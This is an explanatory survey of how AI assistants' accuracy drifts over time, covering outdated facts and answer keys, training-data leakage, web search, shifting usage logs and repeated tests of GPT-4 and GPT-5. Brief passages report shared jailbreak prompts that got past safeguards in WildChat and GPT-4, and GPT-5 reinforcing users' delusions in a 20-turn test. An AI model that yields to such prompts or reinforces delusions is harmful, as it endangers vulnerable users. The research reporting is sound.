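Because some facts stay true for centuries and others for a week, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) proposed that systems predict how long each fact will stay true and be less confident about those likely to have expired. The paper used questions that people had typed into a search engine and whose answers depend on the date. The answers to 48% of these questions changed between 2018 and 2021. T5, an early language model, was trained on the 2018 answers and got 36% of the questions right when graded against the 2018 answers, but 17% when graded against the 2021 answers.

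T5's confidence also became misleading. Zhang and Choi found a confidence threshold above which 55% of its answers were right in 2018. In 2021, only 27% of answers above the same threshold were right. A company that used this threshold and told customers that more than half of the answers it showed were right would have been wrong by 2021, even if it had changed nothing.

They trained another small model on databases of dated facts and on news articles to estimate how long facts stay true. Its estimate was within three years of the true duration for about 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average. When they lowered the question-answering system's confidence in facts older than their predicted lifetime, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy shrank by 50% to 60%. The answers did not improve, but the system was right more often about when to withhold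 one.

The charity could apply the same idea with rougher numbers. Suppose people ask its assistant who holds various public offices, and office-holders serve two years on average. People also ask how to appeal against a parking fine, and those rules last 20 years on average. If changes come at random, the earlier formula applies, and the chance that an answer has changed after *t* years is $1 - e^{-t/d}$, where *d* is the average duration. After one year that is 39% for the office-holders and 5% for the appeal rules. If the charity will accept a 5% chance that an answer is out of date, it has to check office-holders about every five weeks and appeal rules about once a year. Using a one-year limit for both would leave far too many names out of date, while a five-week limit would have staff checking parking rules ten times as often as they need to.

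If 2% of the charity's questions are about office-holders and 10% are about appeals, then about 1.3% of all questions will have a new correct answer after a year. This share is the changed-answer term in the ceiling on the failure rate. Questions about office-holders contribute more than half of it, even though they are less common than questions about appeals. If the charity keeps an old snapshot for stability, the share will keep growing.

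Many facts change at predictable times. British benefit rates usually change in April, so the calendar predicts those changes better than an average does. The age of a fact also matters. The host of the latest Summer Olympics normally changes every four years, so if a model is trained three years after the last Games, its answer will normally be out of date a year later. Zhang and Choi ignored facts' start dates for simplicity, but noted that a complete method would use them.

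### Answer keys that go out of date

Published answer keys also go out of date, as the charity's January key did when Keir Starmer left office. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023. For each question with a time-sensitive answer, they searched the web for the current answer and compared it with the official one. As of July 2025, the share of official answers to these questions that no longer matched the current ones ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ.

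The answer key for one of the sets, SelfAware, lists China as the world's most populous country, but India has since overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Outdated keys caused between 17% and 24% of all answers to time-sensitive questions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to be marked wrong when they were right. For the older Llama 2, the range was 9% to 15%. Outdated keys therefore penalize a more up-to-date model more, and replacing an old model with a newer one could look like a drop in accuracy.

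Suppose one in ten of the charity's test questions is time-sensitive, and grading with an old answer key counts good answers to 20% of those as failures. The assistant's measured failure rate would rise by two percentage points, from 2% to 4%.

Jiang and colleagues probably overstate the problem somewhat. They used an automatic search to find the current answers, and human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of its results accurate. Some answer keys that looked outdated may therefore have been correct, which matters most for Natural Questions, where only 24% of the keys disagreed with the search. The percentages also exclude questions with stable answers. But a search error rate of about 10% is too low to explain a 64% mismatch.

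An answer key is more useful if it records when each fact was true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from databases in which every fact has a start date and an end date. When someone adds a new president to the database, the correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes too. The dates can also be used to check the dates that models give. On average, in 21.7% of cases, the models tested gave the right answer but a wrong date, such as the correct monarch with the wrong year of accession. Marking only the name would miss these errors, which could matter to the charity because its letters to officials may well include dates.

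### Leaked questions that look like staleness

A model that does well on questions from before its cutoff and badly on later ones may lack recent knowledge. Or the earlier questions and their answers may have been in its training data, so that it remembered them and its earlier scores were too high. This leakage is easiest to see in subjects where answers don't expire. A programming puzzle from 2024 is no harder in principle than one from 2022, yet other researchers had reported that models did worse on problems from after their cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems.

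In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested how changing a question's wording affects models' performance when its source stays the same. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems from theorems in recent mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. These drops were small, but older models tested on a separate set of abstracts fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Remembering an abstract helps much more with filling in its missing words than with solving a new problem about the theorem.

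They also reworded the LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and performance no longer fell clearly after the cutoff. Their results for news were more mixed. On multiple-choice questions about events listed in Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 7.6 points after its cutoff with the original wording and by 5.0 points with new wording. Much of the remaining fall probably occurred because the model had no training data about those events. The 2.6-point difference isn't an exact measure of leakage, because rewording may also have made some questions harder or easier.

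Even if scores don't fall after the cutoff, the source material may have leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo2, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but for only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting the questions made the leak harder to detect, but the papers were still in the training data.

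The charity should therefore keep its test questions off the web. If it published all 1,000 with their answers, next year's models might do well on them only because they had seen the answers in training. It could also write a few new questions on the same topics for each test and check whether the assistant does noticeably worse on them.

### What web search repairs

Most chat products now offer web search, so an assistant can look up who the Prime Minister is instead of relying on its training data. Search works well for plain questions about recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days, with 150 new questions a day drawn from the news in six regions. The events were too recent to be in any model's training data. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average, and 91.9% when the weakest, GPT-4o-mini,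 was excluded.

The best models did much better than that. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 questions, and GPT-5 made about one in seven. On a similar test in 2022, the best systems with search were right about 60% of the time. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the improvement is large. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the newer test.

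One error in 22 is about 4.5%, more than twice the 2% failure rate that the charity advertises. These were also factual questions with definite answers. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) is a harder test in which a system has to run several searches, open pages and combine what it finds. It draws its questions automatically from new articles and updates them regularly, which keeps them out of the training data and makes it possible to tell whether a system found an answer by searching or remembered it.

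In medicine, search has helped less. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 two sets of research tools that could look up medical papers. These were the results on their questions about revised guidelines, as percentages correct:

| Model and tools | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
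| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

With 721 questions, changes of one to three points could easily be chance. GPT-5's gains with ToolUniverse are too large for that, and the larger gain is on questions about what an earlier guideline recommended, which a doctor might need to know when reviewing an old case. With the other tools, GPT-5 did no better on current guidelines than it did alone. So a hospital can conclude little from knowing that an assistant has web search until someone tests the particular model with the particular tools.

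### Errors that remain, and a new source of change

Search helps only when a system uses it, and people's questions don't always sound time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 model, without search, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It cited older and less protective American limits. It didn't mention that the level was now the European Union's limit, set in February 2024, or that its information might be old. A question about the latest lead regulations would probably prompt a search, but one about a worker's blood test might not. Estimates of how long facts stay true could help, because a system could use them to search whenever a question involves something that changes often, however the user phrases it.

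Finding the right document may not be enough to produce the right answer. In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the system found the correct guideline, but a general web search also brought in other documents, and the system chose the wrong answer. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources. A person given guidelines from different years, with no note of which one is in force, might have the same trouble.

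Outdated text can also make a model less accurate than it would be without the text. Each BoolQ question comes with a short background passage, and many of these passages are now out of date. Jiang and colleagues found that without the passages, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched current facts slightly more often than the old answer key, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passages it matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points. If the charity's assistant searches a folder of leaflets, a forgotten leaflet from 2019 could mislead it in the same way.

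Giving models recent articles doesn't necessarily stop their performance from falling over time. In a test described in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), models forecast events reported in the daily news, and their accuracy declined as the questions moved further from their training data. Supplying recent articles raised accuracy overall, but it still declined. Leakage may explain part of the decline, because a model may have read the outcomes of the earlier events during training, and articles published before a later event can't give it that advantage.

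Search also makes the system depend on pages that other people control. The charity can keep the same snapshot, system prompt and settings, and its assistant may still answer differently tomorrow because a council has redesigned its website or a search engine has changed its rankings. Search should reduce the harm from changed facts, but it adds a new way for the system's answers to change, for better or worse.

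Live search also makes old tests hard to repeat. If the staff rerun January's questions in December, the assistant will find December's pages. This is a serious problem when testing forecasts on past events, because a search can turn up the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) compares ordinary retrieval with a method that filters out later information. Filtering lowered the score by 0.017 on legal cases, 0.111 on share prices and 0.194 on basketball players' salaries. On share prices, nearly all of the apparent skill at ranking came from information published after the forecast date.

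The charity can partly avoid this problem by saving the pages its assistant retrieves during each test. In December, staff can run the January questions twice, once with the saved pages and once with live search. If the answers from the saved pages have changed by more than chance would explain, something in the assistant has changed. If only the live answers have changed, the staff should check the retrieved pages first.

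## Usage logs and the changing mix of users and prompts

Current answer keys and saved web pages keep the charity's test accurate, but the staff also need to know whether people still ask the questions in it. To find out, they need usage logs, which are records of real conversations with an assistant. Researchers usually have a language model sort the conversations by type, then compare each type's share from month to month.

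Most usage logs are private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes such data as "concentrated in a handful of labs". Outside researchers have to work with figures that providers publish, or with a few public collections whose users may not be typical.

### New users with different habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied six months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chat assistant, from April to September 2024. They drew about 1,000 conversations from each day, and separately collected every conversation of 11,905 users. GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes. In the daily samples, four of the shares changed like this:

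| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Writing or rewriting text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The combined share of traffic for looking up facts and finding websites fell by 16.8 percentage points, so at least that much of the traffic moved to other purposes. The changed-prompt term in the ceiling on the failure rate would therefore be at least 16.8 points. But if the requests that went away failed 1% of the time and those that replaced them failed 6% of the time, as in the charity's case, the failure rate would have risen by only 0.84 points.

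Hicke and Tomlinson tested whether people moved from simple questions to more ambitious ones as they got used to Copilot, by dividing each user's active days into quarters and comparing the first with the last. Among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, no purpose's share of use changed significantly. Among busier users, the shares changed a little, sometimes in the opposite direction to the overall trend. Individuals' messages also became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length, but the changes across the whole population were about three times as large.

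Most of the difference comes from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by the date of their first conversation. Those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the overall trend.

The 13-point fall in lookups may overstate the change in Copilot's traffic as a whole. To follow people from their first conversation, the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, including from the daily samples. If longer-standing users changed their habits as little as these newer users did, the share of lookups across all users would have fallen by less.

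Leaving out earlier users could also have created part of the trend. At the start of April, everyone in the samples was new. By September, the samples also included people who had been coming back for months, and frequent users bring more complex tasks. This can't explain the whole trend, because it also appears among people who were active for only one to four days.

These results suggest that the charity could miss a large change if it followed only its existing users. Suppose 50 caseworkers agree to share their chats every month. Their questions stay the same, and the assistant keeps failing on 2% of them. But the public now sends three-quarters of all messages, and the assistant fails on 4.5% of those. The failure rate over all messages is now about 3.9%, which the staff could detect only by sampling from everyone's current messages.

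### How much individuals change

Some data on ChatGPT use seems to conflict with the Copilot results. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

The two studies count different things. OpenAI's count of tasks is cumulative, so it can never fall. Someone who makes a single picture in March adds to the count permanently, even though what they ask for in August has hardly changed. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the different purposes and subjects in each quarter of a user's active days, and this number fell by about 10% to 30%. People could well try more things in total while doing fewer different things in any one period.

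If caseworkers send 50% more messages and the public does not, the overall mix shifts towards caseworkers' questions, even if neither group changes what it asks about.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found more change within individuals. Its participants' topics became steadily more diverse, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and they increasingly asked about health and mental health. Copilot users' habits over six months in 2024 are therefore not a safe guide to what ChatGPT users do over several years. The increase in health questions is a concern for reliability because a wrong answer about medication can do more harm than one about a film.

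How stable people seem also depends on what researchers measure. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. They used part of WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built the log by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations.

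Zhu and colleagues found that 2,032 regular users kept making new kinds of request at a nearly steady rate, while the number of different phrasings they used soon levelled off. According to the fitted curves, a typical user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 conversations but had phrased them in only three or four ways. Hicke and Tomlinson's broad categories, such as writing text, could therefore hide changes in what individuals ask for.

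### The mix in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures from providers also show large shifts. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of its sample of Claude use, and that education and science had gained share over the previous eight months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) then compared two later samples of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat site:

| Share of conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
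|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change in usage. Some students were on holiday during the February sample, so part of the fall in coursework would reverse when they went back. New sign-ups brought in more casual users, who may stay. Programmers were also moving their work from the chat site to Claude Code, a coding tool that reaches the model through the API. Such a move could change the mix of requests in both products even if customers wanted the same things overall.

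Newer users of Claude also differ from earlier ones. Personal use accounted for 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was still about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about four when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

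People may learn to write better prompts with experience. Alternatively, early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have left. In either case, the failure rate depends on who is asking as well as on the mix of tasks.

ChatGPT's users are changing too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in the first quarter. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that by the second quarter, their share in France and Czechia had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year. By June, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. Where new users live can also affect what they ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that programming was most common in India, at 7.6% of conversations.

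When users change topics, the length of their conversations can change too. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses Australian conversations from WildChat, found a shift over time towards conversational, reflective and personal topics. Conversations about health and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.08 for creating an image. If users move towards topics that need several exchanges, a test of single questions covers less of what they do.

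The charity can treat these figures as a warning, but it can't use them to correct its own estimate. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs from July 2024 to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals usually manage. It leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. The people who write to a British advice charity may also have changed in quite different ways from the users in this data.

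### Weekends and tax deadlines

Some changes in the mix reverse within days. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

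Suppose tax questions normally make up 1% of the charity's traffic, the assistant fails on 10% of them, and its overall failure rate is 2%. If tax questions make up 8% of traffic in the week before a deadline, the overall rate rises to about 2.6%, then falls back after the deadline. Testing only during that week would overestimate the usual failure rate, and testing only a month later would miss the increase.

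Cycles like these can also look like lasting drift. If the charity compares a Tuesday in January with a Saturday in December, it will find more personal questions in December even if its users have not changed. Comparing full weeks removes the weekend effect, but Anthropic's comparison of November with February shows that holidays can still affect the result. Comparing the same weeks a year apart would be safer, although the charity would have to wait a year for its first comparison.

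### Testing models on other people's prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to find out how much a changed mix of prompts affects the quality of answers. Their method, called LENS, starts with 479,000 English opening prompts from WildChat and the answers that OpenAI's models gave. It then works as follows:

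1. Sort the prompts by time, user group or place. For time, they put the prompts in date order and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They formed eight user groups from how early people first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent. The nine places include California, Paris and Tokyo.
2. Finetune a small open model on prompts and answers from one part of the data, such as Tokyo.
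3. Finetune another copy of the same model on prompts that match the planned test, such as other prompts from California.
4. Give both copies 100 new prompts from California, and have GPT-4o choose the better answer to each or declare a tie.

The study trained 81 models, starting from two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3, and tested 192 combinations of training and test prompts.

They also measured how similar the training and test prompts were, using a score called MAUVE. A score near 1 means that the two sets are very alike, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96. These were the average results for the models with mismatched training:

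| Prompts differed by | Combinations | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The paper's summary reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the answer from the model with matching training, not the amount by which the models became worse. The average is high mainly because of the results for user groups and places.

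When only time varied, the model trained on older prompts won about 46% of the comparisons that had a winner. If the age of the prompts made no difference, it would have won about half. The disadvantage tended to grow with the gap between training and testing. For example, on test prompts from month 7, a Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 won 30% of its comparisons with one trained on months 0 to 7 and lost 53%.

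The experiment could understate the effect of time, because the two models shared much of their training period. In that example, about half of the newer model's training prompts came from the same four months as the older model's. But in the comparisons of user groups and places, the two models' training prompts had no groups or places in common. Because of this difference, the 44% and the 88% don't show that a new user group is twice as harmful as the passage of time.

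### Why the losses between groups were so large

Differences between the prompts, as measured by MAUVE score, don't explain how often the models lost. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months, yet models trained on the wrong user group lost about twice as often as models trained on the wrong month. Prompts from Tokyo and California scored 0.54, the same as the average for prompts from different months, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

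Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but some heavy users sent the same long instruction many times with a different message pasted into it. The researchers found several variations of one such instruction in a sample of prompts they read. A model trained on many of these variations would have an advantage when another appeared in the test. That advantage helps in serving those particular users, but it tells us little about serving a new group in general.

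A few prolific people could have had the same effect on the results for places. Both of the paper's example prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sport, so they may have come from one person. Language may also have affected these results. The researchers kept only conversations that software had classified as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

The mismatched models' win rate of only 1% or 2% is also strange. Both copies started from the same model, so the mismatched one should have produced the better answer by luck more often, even on unfamiliar subjects. Someone should repeat the experiment using different users' prompts for training and testing. Until then, the 87% and 88% are weak evidence of how much a new group of users would lower the quality of an assistant's answers.

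LENS compares two models on new prompts, so even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't give the charity a new failure rate. For that, the charity needs to compare one model on old and new prompts. If both models gave acceptable answers every time, one could still lose 88% of the comparisons because its answers were less detailed. An AI judge adds more uncertainty, since it may have preferences that users don't share.

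The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers finetuned each on at most 10,000 prompts. Today's leading assistants have had much broader training, so they may cope better with unfamiliar requests. The results are more relevant to a company that finetunes its own small model on its customers' messages. If the charity trained such a model on caseworkers' questions and then opened it to the public, it should worry more than if it used a leading general-purpose model.

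### Heavy users in the public log

The prompts in LENS date from 2023 and 2024, and the people who wrote them were not typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot with WildChat-4.8M, a larger, later version of the log. Even among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

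The researchers suspect this is because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They identified WildChat users by IP address, which can count one person as several or several people as one. That makes the WildChat results for individuals less certain, but it doesn't affect the differences in the overall mix.

Anthropic describes public collections as leaning towards casual use, which seems to contradict this. The two comparisons may use different baselines. WildChat could have more technical users than a consumer product like Copilot and still have fewer serious work tasks than Claude, where coding is the most common use. The public log would then be a poor substitute for either provider's own records.

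WildChat's trends also differ from Copilot's, and one runs in the opposite direction. Gathering information for a task rose from 12.7% to 19.2% on Copilot, but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% on WildChat between the start of its log and September 2024. If the charity used WildChat to predict how its users would change, it might add test questions of a kind that was becoming less common.

Many conversations in the later log were probably automated jobs rather than chats. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. By that definition, 39% of WildChat-4.8M was templated, and one template appeared about 200,000 times. The templated conversations looked like automated tasks, such as translating recipes or sorting job advertisements.

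Most of this activity came after September 2024, so the 39% does not apply to LENS, which used the earlier log. But LENS also contained templates. One of the most common, an instruction to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appears among Seegmiller and Preum's examples of how prompts changed over time. Part of the change they measured may therefore reflect the popularity of a few copied texts.

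### How users respond to the model

A change to the system can also change what people ask of it. After OpenAI released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. In Brazil and Colombia it was more than 10%. The category had already been growing that year, so the release doesn't explain all of the increase. Still, a test based on messages from before April would have given these requests too little weight.

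People may also phrase their requests differently when they get a new model. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 WildChat users who had become used to GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. They removed the content of each request and measured how much the remaining wording differed between conversations. Most users' wording was nearly the same across their last few GPT-3.5 conversations. Their first few GPT-4 conversations differed from those in wording about as much as a new user's conversations typically differ from one another.

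The difference is too large to be chance, but the new model may not have caused all of it. These users chose to switch, some perhaps because they had a new kind of task. The pairs of conversations on either side of the switch were also further apart than the neighbouring GPT-3.5 conversations they were compared with, so people's wording might have changed somewhat even without a new model. Comparing these users with people who kept using GPT-3.5 over the same period would help to separate these explanations.

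The study also doesn't show whether the new wording led to better answers. Zhu and colleagues mention that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. This suggests old habits can cause failures with a new model until people adapt, but complaints alone don't show how common the problem was or how long it lasted.

If the charity's provider replaces the model, the old test prompts may no longer match what people send. People may word their requests differently for the new model, and they may start asking for things that only the new one can do. The staff might find that the new model does better on January's prompts and still see more failures in use.

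Users also learn from one another, including how to get around a model's safeguards. Zhao, Ren and colleagues found that many of the WildChat prompts written for this purpose were exact copies of texts circulating online. Seven of them appeared almost 10,000 times in total. Depending on the prompt, automatic filters flagged between 16% and 71% of the replies as harmful. A tester who found such a prompt before anyone had shared it might reasonably expect its use to be very rare, but it could become common without any change to the model.

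Providers also change their models in response to users. In April and May 2023, the filters flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. The chatbot's share fell sharply after June, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June. A failure rate measured in May would have been too high by July, even if people had kept sending the same prompts.

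## Repeated tests of the same named model

Testers can check whether a model has changed by sending the same prompts to the same model name on two dates and comparing the answers. This is more direct than studying usage logs, which are a poor guide because people also change their questions over the same period. The result depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose, how they mark the answers, and how much the answers would have varied even if the model had stayed the same.

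### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the subject widely known. It compared the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the June version, and did the same for GPT-3.5.

In one test in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by itself and 1). It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

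But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Combining the figures from the two versions of the paper gives GPT-4's accuracy on the composites alone, and an estimate for someone who asks about any number in that range, where about 11% of numbers are prime:

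| Numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Any number from 1,000 to 20,000 (estimate) | 73% | 89% |

The same two versions of GPT-4 therefore show a fall of 95 points, a fall of 33 or a rise of 16, depending on the mix of prime and composite numbers tested. The rise is not evidence of improvement, because the June version called almost every number composite, which is the correct answer for most numbers.

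### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do, while its behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models get their capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Companies finetune them more cheaply and more often, which can bring out a capability or suppress it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's behavior to vary a good deal over three months and its capabilities to stay largely the same.

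They tested both versions on 500 composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They considered both about equally bad at the task. However, they used only products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in the range are that hard. The March version got 70% of Chen and colleagues' ordinary composites right, so it could identify some of the easier ones.

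The June version's answers don't show whether it had lost that ability, because it hardly wrote anything. The prompt told both versions to think step by step, but the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap depended on whether GPT-4 wrote out its working.

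A second task gave a similar result. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. When GPT-4 was told to think step by step, its score fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, its score rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

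Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the written steps were real calculations. In one answer, the March version listed every prime up to 139 and wrote that none divided 19,997, without doing any division. Chen and colleagues read eight of these answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. They also found slips, such as a claim that 3 does not divide 4,323. Both descriptions seem fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear.

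The charity's 2% is an estimate of behavior, so it is a failure if the assistant could write a good letter but doesn't when a tenant asks for one. The difference between behavior and capability matters more when the charity tries to fix the assistant. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capabilities. If so, the charity might fix the assistant by rewriting its system prompt, whereas a lost capability would require a different model.

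### Code that was right but would not run

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs people's code and checks the results. They asked for only the code. In June, both models put the marks that chat programs use to format code around it, and LeetCode rejected those answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct. Chen and colleagues then removed the extra text and marked the answers again:

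| Share of answers that passed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The right way to grade the answer depends on its use. A programmer who copies the code by hand would hardly notice the marks, but software that runs the answer automatically would fail.

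Formatting affected other results too. GPT-4's score on questions that required several Wikipedia searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. One reason was that the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read. On another test, the models had to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, apparently because the June version capitalised the first letter of its answer.

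GPT-4 also changed in ways unrelated to formatting. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, it gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. With a well-known prompt for getting around its safeguards, it answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4% and 8% of its answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right.

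Chen and colleagues set out to show that large changes can happen on simple tasks, not to measure a typical change. They mention an earlier project, ChatLog, that followed ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were under 5%. Chen and colleagues' figures are therefore a bad basis for predicting how much the charity's failure rate will change.

Customers could also tell that the model had changed. OpenAI had dated both versions and let customers choose between them, at least for the few months that it kept old snapshots available, but it had not explained how the versions differed. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

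### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

When a model changes but keeps its name, the change is harder to study because testers usually can't query the old version. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) were able to study such a change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* because someone else had already run the test. They were studying how chatbots respond to people with delusions or conspiracy theories. In the test, another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user for 20 turns, starting with a message about, for example, hidden signs in everyday noise. A grader then counts harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rates the strength of each from 1 to 3.

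The test comes from Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, which has results from mid-August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its 30 conversations through the same alias, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August the harmful score had been about ten times the helpful one, but by October the helpful score was higher by roughly the same margin. GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same.

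Those comparisons use grades from GPT-5. Student graders also marked the October conversations and found a smaller imbalance, with a helpful score of 5.05 and a harmful score of 1.95. Nobody reports student grades for August, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

The two teams' runs differed in ways that might explain this. Paech's software shows the judge several replies at a time, while Kirgis and colleagues had each reply graded as it came. Paech also counts claims of consciousness, which Kirgis and colleagues left out, and the software has an option to insert extra text into the prompts. Any of these differences should have affected GPT-4o as well, but GPT-4o isn't a perfect control, because its October conversations were so lopsided (12.70 harmful to 0.29 helpful) that a moderate change in the grading might not have shown.

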